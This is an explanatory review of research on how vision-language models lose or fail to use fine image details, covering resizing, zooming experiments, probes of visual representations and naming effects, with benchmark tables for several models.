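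Several models improved when the image was enlarged by half, then declined as it grew further, while others got worse immediately. Across the enlarged versions, Qwen3-VL-8B kept an average of 68% of its originally correct answers, compared with 87% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model of similar size. Mistral's Pixtral was the steadiest, at 89%, but it kept only 52% when the researchers added white space along one dimension, which gave the image an unusual shape. Adding white space along both dimensions produced more tokens but did less harm. Schild and de Melo conclude that unfamiliar proportions hurt these models more than a larger number of tokens does.

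Resizing also corrected between 29% and 49% of the originally wrong answers on average, across models and types of change. Llama 3.2 11B got about half of the questions wrong at first, but only 11% wrong on every version of the image. Schild and de Melo's inference that few of the errors come from a lasting inability to solve the problem is too strong, because some of the corrected answers will be lucky guesses and every extra version of the image gives the model another try. The right answers that became wrong after resizing are better evidence that size itself matters, at least for models that answer the same image consistently.

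The benchmarks also contain many questions about large, obvious things, so the study measures how stable answers are and doesn't give a threshold for small details. Enlarging only the region that holds the answer is different because it gives that region more tokens without adding clutter. In a side test on large photos, Schild and de Melo replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white, and every model they tested did better.

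### Large details that models still miss

Models miss some details that are hundreds of pixels tall. For *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) hid two large characters in a 900 × 900 image made of colored dots, like the plates doctors use to test for color blindness. The characters differ from the background only in the color of their dots, and people read them in a few seconds. The researchers also showed the models the same characters as plain white shapes on black.

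| Reader | Two-digit numbers, plain shapes | Two-digit numbers, dots | Letters and digits, dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained for the task | – | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 33.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 19.0% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 96.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a small image classifier from 2015, on only 2,000 of these images of characters made of dots. It had the advantage of learning only this task, but its success shows that the images contain enough information to identify the characters. The large models could name the characters when they were plain, so they failed at grouping dots into a shape. GPT-4.1 did better when the images were smaller, scoring 49% at 300 pixels a side and 34% at 900. Shrinking an image blurs the dots together, as squinting does. With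 100 images per size, the error ranges overlap slightly, but GPT-4.1 mini also improved on smaller images, from 18% to 39%.

Those models are now old, but the weakness persists. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a system that screens content for a live service. Each contains text hidden in its broad pattern of light and dark, such as a web address for an illicit promotion. They scored each transcription from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the correct text.

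| Reader | Original image | Shrunk to an eighth of each side | Shrunk to 40 × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Peng and colleagues sought out real failures, so these scores are probably lower than the models would get on hidden text in general. Shrinking the images helped Gemini and the Qwen models a great deal but didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. To find out why it helped, the researchers kept Qwen3.5-9B at 64 visual tokens while blurring the image more strongly. Its score rose from 29 to 67, so the fine texture had been hiding the larger shapes.

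The two studies disagree about the cause. Grover and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 500 of their dot images. It still scored 0% on them and could no longer read the plain shapes, and they suggest the architecture is the cause. But Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 5,900 examples, more than half of them hidden-text images, and guided it with a copy of the model that was given a shrunken view and the correct answer. Its score on the original images rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Qwen's basic design did not prevent it from reading the text, so Gemma's failure more likely reflects how the researchers trained it.

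Models can also misread which way a letter faces, whatever its size. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave the chat versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok eye charts made of 61 letter Es, each facing one of four ways, with the letters getting smaller from row to row. In its fast mode, Claude read every letter correctly on a chart where all of them faced down but none on a chart where all of them faced up. It usually reported the upward letters as facing down, and it misread even the largest ones. Gemini also scored 0% on the upward chart, while GPT scored 97%. Claude had scored 98.6% overall on the same charts when the researchers used its API with a full set of instructions.

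## Was the detail lost when the image was shrunk, or was it there and unread?

Zooming in on a detail often turns a model's wrong answer into a right one. When the first pass had about 17 times fewer pixels than the source, an oracle zoom raised three open models' accuracy on V\* from 48–59% to 91–92%. But a crop changes several things at once, so this gain alone doesn't show that the first pass lacked the necessary pixels. A crop may contain pixels that the first pass never received, and it also spreads the detail over more visual tokens, removes the surroundings, and gives the language model the relevant evidence a second time. Researchers have proposed an explanation based on each of these changes, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

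### Four explanations for one improvement

The simplest explanation is that shrinking the image destroys the detail before the encoder receives it. Ge and colleagues associate this view with Li and colleagues' FineSightBench study. It fits the yogurt label, whose characters are less than two pixels wide once the fridge photo shrinks to 0.8 megapixels. It also fits results on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large images. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* reports that, with a fixed number of visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 73.9% on 4K images and 70.4% on 8K images, which have four times as many pixels to represent with the same tokens. GPT-4o's score also fell by 3.5 points.

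The detail may also survive the shrinking but cover too few patches for the encoder to make it out. Thapa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dragonfly*, tested this on a now old design by training models that differed only in how they received images. The baseline shrank every image to 336 × 336 pixels. A variant doubled the width and height of that shrunken image, cut the result into four crops and encoded each separately. It then averaged neighboring vectors to get 576 visual tokens, the same number as the baseline. The variant had no extra information about the image, but its encoder used four times as many patches on each detail. Its score rose from 40.0 to 57.4 on TextVQA and from 21.6 to 52.4 on ChartQA, which asks questions about charts. Making the enlarged copy from the original image instead raised the scores to 61.2 and 56.6. More than four fifths of the total gain on each test therefore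 came without any added detail from the original.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, attribute the errors to interference from the rest of the image. They tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on V\* and found that enlarging the whole photo gave no stable gain, and sometimes lowered accuracy when the question concerned two objects. When they gradually covered everything outside the relevant region, accuracy rose steadily. It rose further when they trimmed the resulting blank areas, and fell when they added more blank space. Covering the background adds neither pixels nor tokens to the target, so neither of the other explanations accounts for the gain. But it also shows the model where to look, so the gain could come from easier searching as well as from less interference.

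The last explanation is that the evidence is already in the visual tokens and the language model fails to use it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Once Is Enough*, deleted visual tokens partway through the language model's layers. At most layers, keeping only the tokens inside the correct region worked better than keeping an equal number of random tokens, and sometimes better than keeping the whole image. Their method picks out the relevant tokens without re-encoding anything. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's V\* score by 9.9 points, and the average gain across five models was 3.1 points. They note that the method can't help when the encoder has already lost the detail. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) starts from the same idea and inserts the stored vectors for the relevant region into the model's input a second time.

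Mao and colleagues found that hiding some of the background helped but hiding most of it hurt, whereas Liu and colleagues found that results kept improving as more of it was hidden. Schild and de Melo found that a white border on all sides hurt most models only slightly, which suggests that the blank space in Liu and colleagues' images was less of a problem than the clutter it replaced.

### Testing one error at a time

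The evidence for all four explanations is mainly average scores, which can't show which explanation applies to a particular error. Ge and colleagues therefore collected errors that an oracle zoom corrected, and looked for the smallest part of the zoom that would have corrected each one. They used three sets of questions that mark the region containing the answer.

- Some V\* questions ask for an attribute of a small object, such as its color, and others ask how two objects are placed relative to each other.
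- ZoomBench comes from Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*. Its 845 questions cover counting, reading text, color, structure, material and identification. A strong vision-language model wrote questions about small crops, and people then checked each question against both the crop and the full image. Ge and colleagues dropped one question because its listed answer was not among the options.
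- Each TextVQA question, about text in a photo, comes with ten people's answers. Ge and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from those for which *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), a study of automatic cropping, had released the location of the text.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B at several pixel budgets, from about one-seventeenth of the source image's pixels up to full resolution, or as close to it as the model allowed. TextVQA's photos have only about one megapixel, so they needed smaller budgets to be shrunk by the same factor. InternVL3 could not be tested on them because its smallest possible input is too large.

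The design depends on distinguishing the source image from the received image, the resized version that reached the encoder. Ge and colleagues rebuilt the received image exactly, using each model's own software. Enlarging a crop of the received image adds no detail, but a crop of the source image can contain detail that never reached the model.

For every error, the researchers kept the first pass fixed and tried eight second looks.

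| What the model gets | Encodes again? | Origin of the pixels | Remedy it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, plus a repeat of the region's stored tokens | No | Stored tokens | Reuse |
| Only the region's stored tokens, in new positions | No | Stored tokens | Reuse |
| Only the region's stored tokens, in their old positions | No | Stored tokens | Reuse |
| The image with everything outside the region painted one color | Yes | Received image | Isolation |
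| The image, plus a crop of the region at its existing size | Yes | Received image | Isolation |
| The image, plus a source crop shrunk to that same size | Yes | Source image | None (control) |
| The image, plus an enlarged crop | Yes | Received image | Enlargement |
| The image, plus a source crop of the same final size | Yes | Source image | New pixels (the oracle zoom) |

A second look might change an answer by luck or because it makes the input longer. So the researchers paired each one with a sham control, in which they did the same thing to a random region of the same size. If enlarging a patch of empty fridge shelf also corrects the date, the improvement has nothing to do with the label. They counted an error as fixed only if the model gave the right answer and, on multiple-choice questions, assigned it a higher probability than all the other options combined.

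Ge and colleagues studied errors that the oracle zoom fixed but its sham did not, and found 2,753 such cases. A question can appear several times in that total because they asked it of several models at several budgets. They then assigned each case to the least demanding remedy that fixed it while the matching sham failed. Reuse ranks first because the encoder doesn't run again, followed by isolation, enlargement and new pixels. They could do this for the 2,202 cases in which the first pass had at most half as many pixels as the source, since otherwise the received and source crops are nearly the same.

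Three of their V\* examples show how the assignment works. Qwen2.5-VL needed only a crop at the existing size to answer a question about a dog. A bag's purple color was visible in a similar crop, but the model could name it only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels. The model needed the source image to identify a spider on a sail, and it called the spider a bird after every second look that didn't use that image.

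The labels rank remedies by how much computation they need, so they don't necessarily identify causes. For instance, giving a model only the region's stored tokens also removes the background, so some cases labeled as reuse may be cases where the background distracted the model.

### How much does a crop enlarge the detail?

The enlargement depends on how many tokens the region had at first and how many it has afterwards. If the region covered n tokens on the first pass and the crop gets K tokens, each side grows by

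m = √(K / n)

The formula has a square root because the number of tokens is proportional to area, while m is a ratio of lengths. For a region of 3 × 3 tokens (n = 9) and a crop of 256 tokens, m = √(256 / 9), or about 5.3. Pixel widths give the same answer. With 28-pixel tokens, the region is 84 pixels wide and the crop is 448 pixels wide, and 448 / 84 is about 5.3.

The yogurt label is smaller. Under Ge and colleagues' rules a region covers at least 2 × 2 tokens, so n is 4 and m is 8. The label, 10 pixels wide in the received image, becomes about 80 pixels wide in the crop. A crop from the received image only enlarges the blur, while a crop from the source keeps the 40 pixels of real detail that the phone recorded.

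### What repaired the errors

Even when the first pass had 17 times fewer pixels than the source, enlarging the pixels that the model had already received fixed 69–73% of the errors on V\* and 47–50% on TextVQA, depending on the model. Enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. Therefore, at least on V\*, missing pixels did not cause most of the errors that a zoom repaired.

The simpler remedies fixed far fewer errors. Pooled over V\* and ZoomBench, repeating the region's stored tokens fixed 4–9% of errors, against 1–4% for its sham control. A crop at the existing size fixed 20–27%. The control in the sixth row of the table fixed almost exactly the same errors as that crop, so the origin of the pixels made almost no difference at that size. Enlarging the region helped much more. The effect is especially clear in InternVL3, where the language model receives one 256-token tile for a small crop,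 enlarged or not. The crop fixed 21% of errors at its existing size and 74% when enlarged.

These percentages overlap because several remedies may fix the same error. The table for Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore assigns each repaired error only to the least demanding remedy that fixes it, and gives the results as percentages of all repaired errors.

| Questions | Times fewer pixels than the source | Errors | Reuse | Isolation | Enlargement | New pixels |
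|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 17 | 75 | 9 | 17 | 45 | 28 |
| V\* | 4 | 42 | 21 | 17 | 40 | 21 |
| ZoomBench | 17 | 128 | 9 | 14 | 40 | 38 |
| ZoomBench | 4 | 127 | 19 | 28 | 29 | 24 |
| TextVQA | 18 | 237 | 6 | 9 | 33 | 51 |
| TextVQA | 4 | 89 | 22 | 17 | 37 | 24 |

Averaged over the models, 23% of the repaired errors on V\*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA needed new pixels when the images were shrunk the most. At fourfold shrinkage, the shares were 12%, 23% and 23%. After adjusting for target size, each doubling of the shrinkage factor multiplied the odds that an error needed new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6.

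On V\* and ZoomBench, enlargement was the least intensive remedy that worked for 42% of errors about targets smaller than half a token, and for 27% of errors about targets larger than eight tokens. The share of errors that needed new pixels showed no such trend with target size.

Different questions fail at different levels of shrinkage, so part of the shift could come from comparing different questions. Ge and colleagues checked this with the 304 cases on V\* and ZoomBench in which the same model needed a zoom for the same question at both levels. The share that needed new pixels fell from 45% at the coarser level to 16% at the finer one. At the finer level, 93 cases no longer needed new pixels, and five newly needed them. The researchers also drew a fresh random region for every sham, and at least 95% of the errors kept their label.

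### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Ge and colleagues argue that the competing explanations apply at different pixel budgets. Liu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL use up to 16,384 tokens per image, enough for a typical V\* photo at full size. At that resolution a crop adds almost no new pixels, and Ge and colleagues found that isolation and reuse repaired most of the errors. Thapa and colleagues shrank every image to 336 pixels a side, and enlarging what remained brought most of the benefit. When images were shrunk the most, and especially when they contained text, up to half of the errors could be fixed only with the source image, as the missing-pixels explanation predicts.

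This account is persuasive at the extremes, although one extreme is true by construction. When the received image is the same as the source, a crop can't add pixels, so missing pixels can't explain the error. The pattern is less clear between the extremes. Ge and colleagues write that enlargement dominates at moderate shrinkage, but at a factor of 4 on ZoomBench the four remedies have fairly even shares for all three models. A designer who knows the pixel budget can estimate how often new pixels will be necessary, but can't tell which remedy a given error needs.

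The token budget also doesn't explain all of the gains in *HiDe*. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test with a limit of 512 tokens per image, their method still raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* from 59.7% to 73.3%. But the method cuts the relevant regions out of the original photo, so at a low limit it adds new pixels as well as removing clutter, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

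Ge and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of reuse, copying or keeping the tokens that enter the language model. Mao and colleagues select tokens from the language model's middle layers, after the question has influenced them, and that may recover more. The small share for reuse in Ge and colleagues' test is therefore a minimum for how often the evidence was already in the tokens.

A training experiment gives separate evidence that models can overlook details they have received. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 74,000 synthetic questions about small regions of images. A stronger model wrote the questions and answers from close-up crops, but Qwen had to answer from the full image at full resolution. Its ZoomBench score on full images rose from 38% to 58%, close to the 63% the original model scored when given the correct crop. The test questions were made in much the same way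 as the training questions, which probably inflates the result. On V\*, which others built, the score rose from 86% to 91%.

### How large does the detail have to be?

If enlarging a region works, enlarging it more should help until the detail is large enough. Ge and colleagues enlarged each region by several fixed factors, using either the pixels the model received or those of the source image. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors that this fixed when the images had been shrunk the most.

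| Questions | Pixels from | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | Received image | 22 | 37 | 62 | 82 | 82 |
| V\* | Source image | 22 | 50 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| ZoomBench | Received image | 12 | 17 | 39 | 54 | 62 |
| ZoomBench | Source image | 12 | 34 | 80 | 96 | 99 |
| TextVQA | Received image | 4 | 39 | 56 | 58 | 52 |
| TextVQA | Source image | 4 | 68 | 90 | 94 | 96 |

The source-image rows approach 100% partly because an error entered the study only if a crop from the source had fixed it, so the received-image rows are more informative. On V\* and ZoomBench, the models needed the region enlarged 6 to 12 times per side to get most of the benefit, or 36 to 144 times as many tokens for that region. On TextVQA, the benefit had leveled off by about 4 times enlargement, and the models did worse at 32 times than at 8.

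Objects and text probably differ because questions about them need different kinds of detail. A handful of blurred pixels can still show that a bag is purple, and enlarging them makes the color easier to read. Reading letters requires telling their strokes apart, and enlarging an image can't separate strokes that shrinking has merged. For the same reason, the gap between the received and source images stays wide on TextVQA.

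Enlarging a small object also helped when the model already had every pixel of it. At this level of shrinkage, a crop enlarged about 4 times per side shows the source image at its own resolution. Enlarging it 8 times adds no further source pixels, yet it fixed another 8 to 27 points of the errors on V\* and ZoomBench. This fits the gains the two Qwen models made from a crop on V\* at full resolution.

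Even at the strongest shrinkage, 68–94% of the errors could be fixed without new pixels, counting any error fixed by a simpler remedy or by an enlarged crop of any size. That range is generous because the model gets up to eleven tries at different crop sizes, and enlarging a random region fixed 2–14% of the errors at one or more sizes. Ge and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a crop size only if enlarging a random region at that size did not fix the error. The lower figures, which count only fixes at one fixed crop size, are a safer guide to what a single extra crop would do.

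Those figures suggest enlarging what the model already has before fetching the original. Ge and colleagues simulated this on the V\* and ZoomBench errors, having the model fetch source pixels only when it gave its own answer less than 90% probability. It fetched them for 36–68% of the errors and kept 81–98% of the repairs. Trying the stored tokens first worked worse, because the model more often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

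### When nobody marks the region

Every result so far depends on someone supplying the correct region. In ordinary use the model has to find it, and these models often can't. Ge and colleagues asked each model to draw a box around the part of the received image that it needed. When the images were shrunk the most, the boxes covered the center of the target for 19–62% of questions. Qwen2.5-VL gave no box for 38% of V\* questions, and InternVL3 drew boxes too large to be useful. With the models' own boxes, 33–78% of the errors remained after every second look, including the crop from the source image.

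Finding the detail is therefore often a bigger obstacle than reading it, at least when the model's first pass uses a coarse version of the image. Shrinking a target to a few pixels makes it hard both to find and to read. When images from the V\* benchmark were shrunk fourfold instead of seventeenfold for the first pass, Qwen2.5-VL's boxes covered the target 46% of the time instead of 19%.

A model's attention may locate a detail better than the bounding box it outputs. Liu and colleagues used the attention from each meaningful word in the question, such as "dress" or "logo", to choose regions of V\* photos. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these regions covered 91% of the target area, compared with 66% for the older cropping method from *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. However, less than a tenth of the regions' area was on the target. The photos were also close to full resolution, so the result doesn't show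 that the method would work after heavy shrinking.

The study's percentages also exclude errors that zooming doesn't fix, which were the majority of errors on ZoomBench at every budget. Zooming changed 2–4% of V\* answers and 3–6% of ZoomBench answers from right to wrong. On TextVQA at full resolution, Qwen3-VL scored 75.3% without the zoom and 75.2% with it.

### Do larger models fail the same way?

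Ge and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same series of tests on a frontier model. The nearest evidence is Wei and colleagues' comparison of full images with correct crops on ZoomBench, but all the models in that comparison now have successors.

| Model | Full image | Correct crop only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 63% | 25 |
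| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 72% | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | 70% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 78% | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56% | 73% | 17 |

The larger models did better on both full images and crops, but the gap between the two barely narrowed from Qwen's small model to its large one. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 9 points from the crop on questions about text and 26 on counting. The comparison can't separate the four explanations, because replacing the full image with the crop changed the background, the number of tokens and possibly the pixels together. It also favors the crop, since the questions were originally about crops.

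Distraction may matter less in larger models. Liu and colleagues' method added 13.0 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* but only 2.7 to the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger model started from 88%, so it had less room to improve, but the smaller model also gained more on HR-Bench's 8K images, where both started near 70%. The gains there were 7.5 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger.

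The evidence for proprietary models comes from experiments with other aims. In Vohra and Xu's eye exam, the two Claude models' thresholds rose almost in proportion when the largest images were shrunk further, as they would if pixels were missing. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' study, in which a large share of text errors needed the source image. Shi and colleagues got a gain from raising Gemini 3.8's token budget, which suggests the model had too few tokens, but the higher budget may also have let more pixels through.

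Outsiders could run much of Ge and colleagues' test on these models. Before uploading a photo, they can shrink it to a size that the service won't resize, so they know exactly which pixels the model receives. They can then add an enlarged crop from either the shrunken copy or the original and compare the answers. Only the parts that reuse stored tokens require access to the model's internals.

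## Why do models fail to report details that their own representations contain?

When Ge and colleagues gave a model its own stored tokens a second time, this corrected few of its errors. The tokens may still have held the detail, because a language model that can't use a vector may not be able to use a copy of it either. Other researchers bypass the language model by reading the vectors directly, then compare the result with the model's written answer. On many tasks, the vectors yield the right answer when the model writes a wrong one. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how many misread details it explains.

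### Reading an answer without the language model

The usual tool is the linear probe, the simple classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on photos of aircraft and dogs. It takes a vector v from inside the model and computes a score for each possible answer k:

score(k) = w(k) · v + b(k)

The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights w and b to labeled examples without changing the vision-language model. For the yogurt, they could train a probe on thousands of date labels to sort vectors by month. If the probe correctly picks June where the model writes "July", the vector contained enough information to identify the month, and the mistake arose later.

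Some readouts need no training. For example, to find which of four marked points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another, researchers can compare the vector at that point with the vectors at the four candidates and pick the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

A trained probe can mislead if it learns the task from its training examples instead of reading information the model already represents. To check for this, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also trained their probes on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that does well on real labels and badly on shuffled ones is probably reading information already in the vectors. They placed probes after the encoder, after the projector and at the language model's output, and compared the probes' results with the model's written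 answers. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Probe after encoder | Probe after projector | Probe at language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming dog breeds and bird species | 7 | 92 | 88 | 30 | 27 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25 | 93 | 94 | 81 | 81 |
| Saying whether an object is left, right, above or below | 25 | 50 | 51 | 61 | 63 |

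For breeds and species, nearly all the loss came after the projector. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the joint training of the projector and language model, where only 0.17% of the examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helped but did not close the gap. In LLaVA-NEXT, accuracy on dogs rose from 31% with 7 billion parameters to 49% with 34 billion, while the encoder probe stayed near 90%, though the probe had learned the breed names from its labels.

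The bottom row shows how a probe can miss information that a vector holds. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures spatial arrangement poorly, but written answers reach 63%, while a language model without the image scored only 26%. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain more about the arrangement than the probe extracted. The researchers gave the probe an average of all the image's vectors, which obscures which patch held which object. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a detail is missing.

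### Two circles in 2024

In the best-known early study of this kind, now dated, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (*Vision language models are blind*, 2024) drew simple shapes and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models questions such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, and which letter in a word has a red ring around it. The four models averaged 58% over seven tasks, where guessing would give 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 78%. The models did much better, and on some tasks almost perfectly, when the shapes or letters were farther apart.

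The researchers then probed the encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5. The probes solved the circle and line-crossing tasks at least 99.47% of the time. From this, the researchers concluded that the encoder had enough information and the language model failed to turn it into an answer. They chose these tasks because they were arguably the simplest of the seven. The result doesn't extend to counting overlapping pentagons, on which the four large models averaged 31%.

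A comparison within one model family also suggests that the language model contributes to these failures. The 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same vision encoder, but the larger one was much better at naming the ringed letter.

Small models still do poorly on these tasks. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a leaderboard with scores from April 2026, gives Qwen3-VL-8B 62%, InternVL3.5-8B 45%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5 Nano 40% each. It lists no flagship models, so the evidence on those comes from similar tests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but not Google's Gemini models, consistently solved many of its author's own image problems. GPT-6 Astra also did well on HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, so the 2024 scores no longer describe the strongest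 models.

### Encoders against the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the comparison more systematic. They tested four frozen vision encoders, both alone and connected by a trained projector to the same language model, Vicuna. Because each encoder was identical in both settings, any drop in accuracy with the language model had to arise after the encoder.

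The six tasks need little outside knowledge. In three of them, the solver matches a marked point in one picture to one of four candidate points in another. In the other three, the solver decides which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which picture shows a different object from the rest. The table gives the results in percent for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

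| Task | Guessing | Readout from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25 | 54 | 23 | 30 |
| Match the same spot in two views of a scene | 25 | 82 | 17 | 25 |
| Match parts that serve the same function | 25 | 41 | 16 | 15 |
| Closer object | 50 | 89 | 65 | 60 |
| Same painting style | 50 | 68 | 53 | 45 |
| Odd object out | about 33 | 60 | 32 | 31 |

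The full model usually scored near chance and did little better than with a blank image. The other three encoders showed the same pattern, as did Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder and language model to work together.

To find where the information stopped being useful, Fu and colleagues then repeated the readout at successive layers of the projector and the language model. It generally kept working, though on some tasks its performance dropped sharply in the language model's final layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt made little difference, so the wording of the question was not the main obstacle.

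Finally, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. Afterwards, one of its early layers attended more to the marked points and their letters. The researchers conclude that the language model's ability to use visual vectors is the bottleneck.

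However, their readout had an easier task than the full model. On the matching tasks, the researchers located the marked points themselves, sampled the vectors there and applied a fixed comparison rule. The full model received both pictures stitched together at a height of only 224 pixels. It had to find the red circles, read the letters beside them and interpret the question before it could compare anything. The shift in attention after tuning suggests that finding the points was part of the difficulty. For depth, the readout also included a decoder the researchers had trained for ten epochs on another dataset.

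Not every encoder's output contained a good answer. CLIP, whose relatives many vision-language models use, reached only 30% on matching parts by function, five points above guessing. The readouts show that the encoder often preserved usable information, but the gap overstates how much the language model lost.

### Does a detail need a name?

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain the gap in *VLMs Need Words* by arguing that a vision-language model does well when it can turn what it sees into a word and then reason about the word. To match a bicycle pedal across two photos, for example, the model can identify the pedal in one and look for a pedal in the other, without comparing the two areas visually. This method fails for the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube because the joint has no everyday name.

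They tested the idea on photos of 18 kinds of vehicle, animal and household object. They sorted the marked points by hand into parts with well-known names and parts without, which gave about 11,400 named and 11,800 unnamed matching questions, each with four options. They then built two artificial tests to control size, resolution and occlusion:

- In the shape test, familiar shapes such as stars and circles competed with "squiggles", closed curves that a program drew through random points.
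- In the face test, the familiar faces were celebrities whom the tested model could identify, and the unfamiliar ones were computer-generated people. An image generator made four new pictures of every person, so its quirks affected both groups. All the faces were of East Asian men, which prevented models from matching people by sex or ethnicity.

The models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The researchers also compared the vectors at the marked regions directly and reported the layer where this comparison worked best. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

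| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout from the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The gap between the readout and the better of the two answers was 3 points for named parts and 14 for unnamed ones. For squiggles it was 29 points, compared with almost none for familiar shapes. For faces, the two gaps were both about 8 points, so this model's face results give the theory little support. Smaller models had wider gaps. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29% of the squiggle questions correctly, barely above guessing, while the readout reached 74%.

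Written reasoning lowered the models' accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. Shahgir and colleagues found that the models described the squiggles in invented terms that misled them. *Position* made a similar argument about details that are hard to put into words.

Researchers used the logit lens to see whether the models convert pictures into words. The lens takes a vector from a middle layer of the language model and passes it through the model's last step, which turns vectors into words, as though the computation had finished. In Gemma 3 12B, the lens produced unrelated words for a visual token on a star up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34, and finally "five". It produced "legs" for a token on a squiggle.

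They then measured how different the words for two shapes were, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

If one shape gave "star", "pointed" and "five" and another gave "circle", "round" and "five", they would share one of five distinct words, for a distance of 0.8. Distances were larger between familiar shapes and faces than between unfamiliar ones through most of the language model.

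The readout itself was weaker on unfamiliar things, falling from 100% to 86% on shapes and from 69% to 62% on object parts. The vectors therefore distinguish unnamed things less well, and a missing name can explain only the loss beyond that.

### Teaching names, or teaching comparison

If models fail because a shape has no name, giving it one should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name individual squiggles, using ordinary words such as "cup", human names such as "John", or random six-character strings. Each training question used one image with at most two shapes, so the models never practiced comparing shapes between images. The table shows the percentage of squiggle-matching questions the models answered correctly after this training.

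| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every kind of name helped both models, but the best kind differed between them. After training, Qwen matched one "brick" to another "brick" in its written reasoning without referring to the curves. With ordinary words as names, Qwen also scored above the 74% that the readout had reached before training, so the readout's comparison rule did not limit what a model could learn to do with the shapes.

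Models can also improve through training on the matching task itself, without being taught names. The researchers trained fresh copies of the same two models on 1,000 pairs of images containing squiggles of medium complexity. On new squiggles of the same complexity, both models' accuracy rose from about 30% to 98.7%. A model that relied on learned names would have had none for these shapes. Both models also did well on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, scoring at least 99% on the simplest ones. Accuracy fell on the most complex shapes, to 61% for Qwen on squiggles and 63% on mazes. Training also improved performance on real pictures, by 16 points on faces and 11 on object parts for Qwen, and by 9 and 6 points for Gemma.

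This training led to higher accuracy than training on ordinary names, but the words from the logit lens were less distinct. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to compare shapes visually, and that the original failure was a tendency learned in earlier training rather than a limit of their design. The transfer to mazes is good evidence for this.

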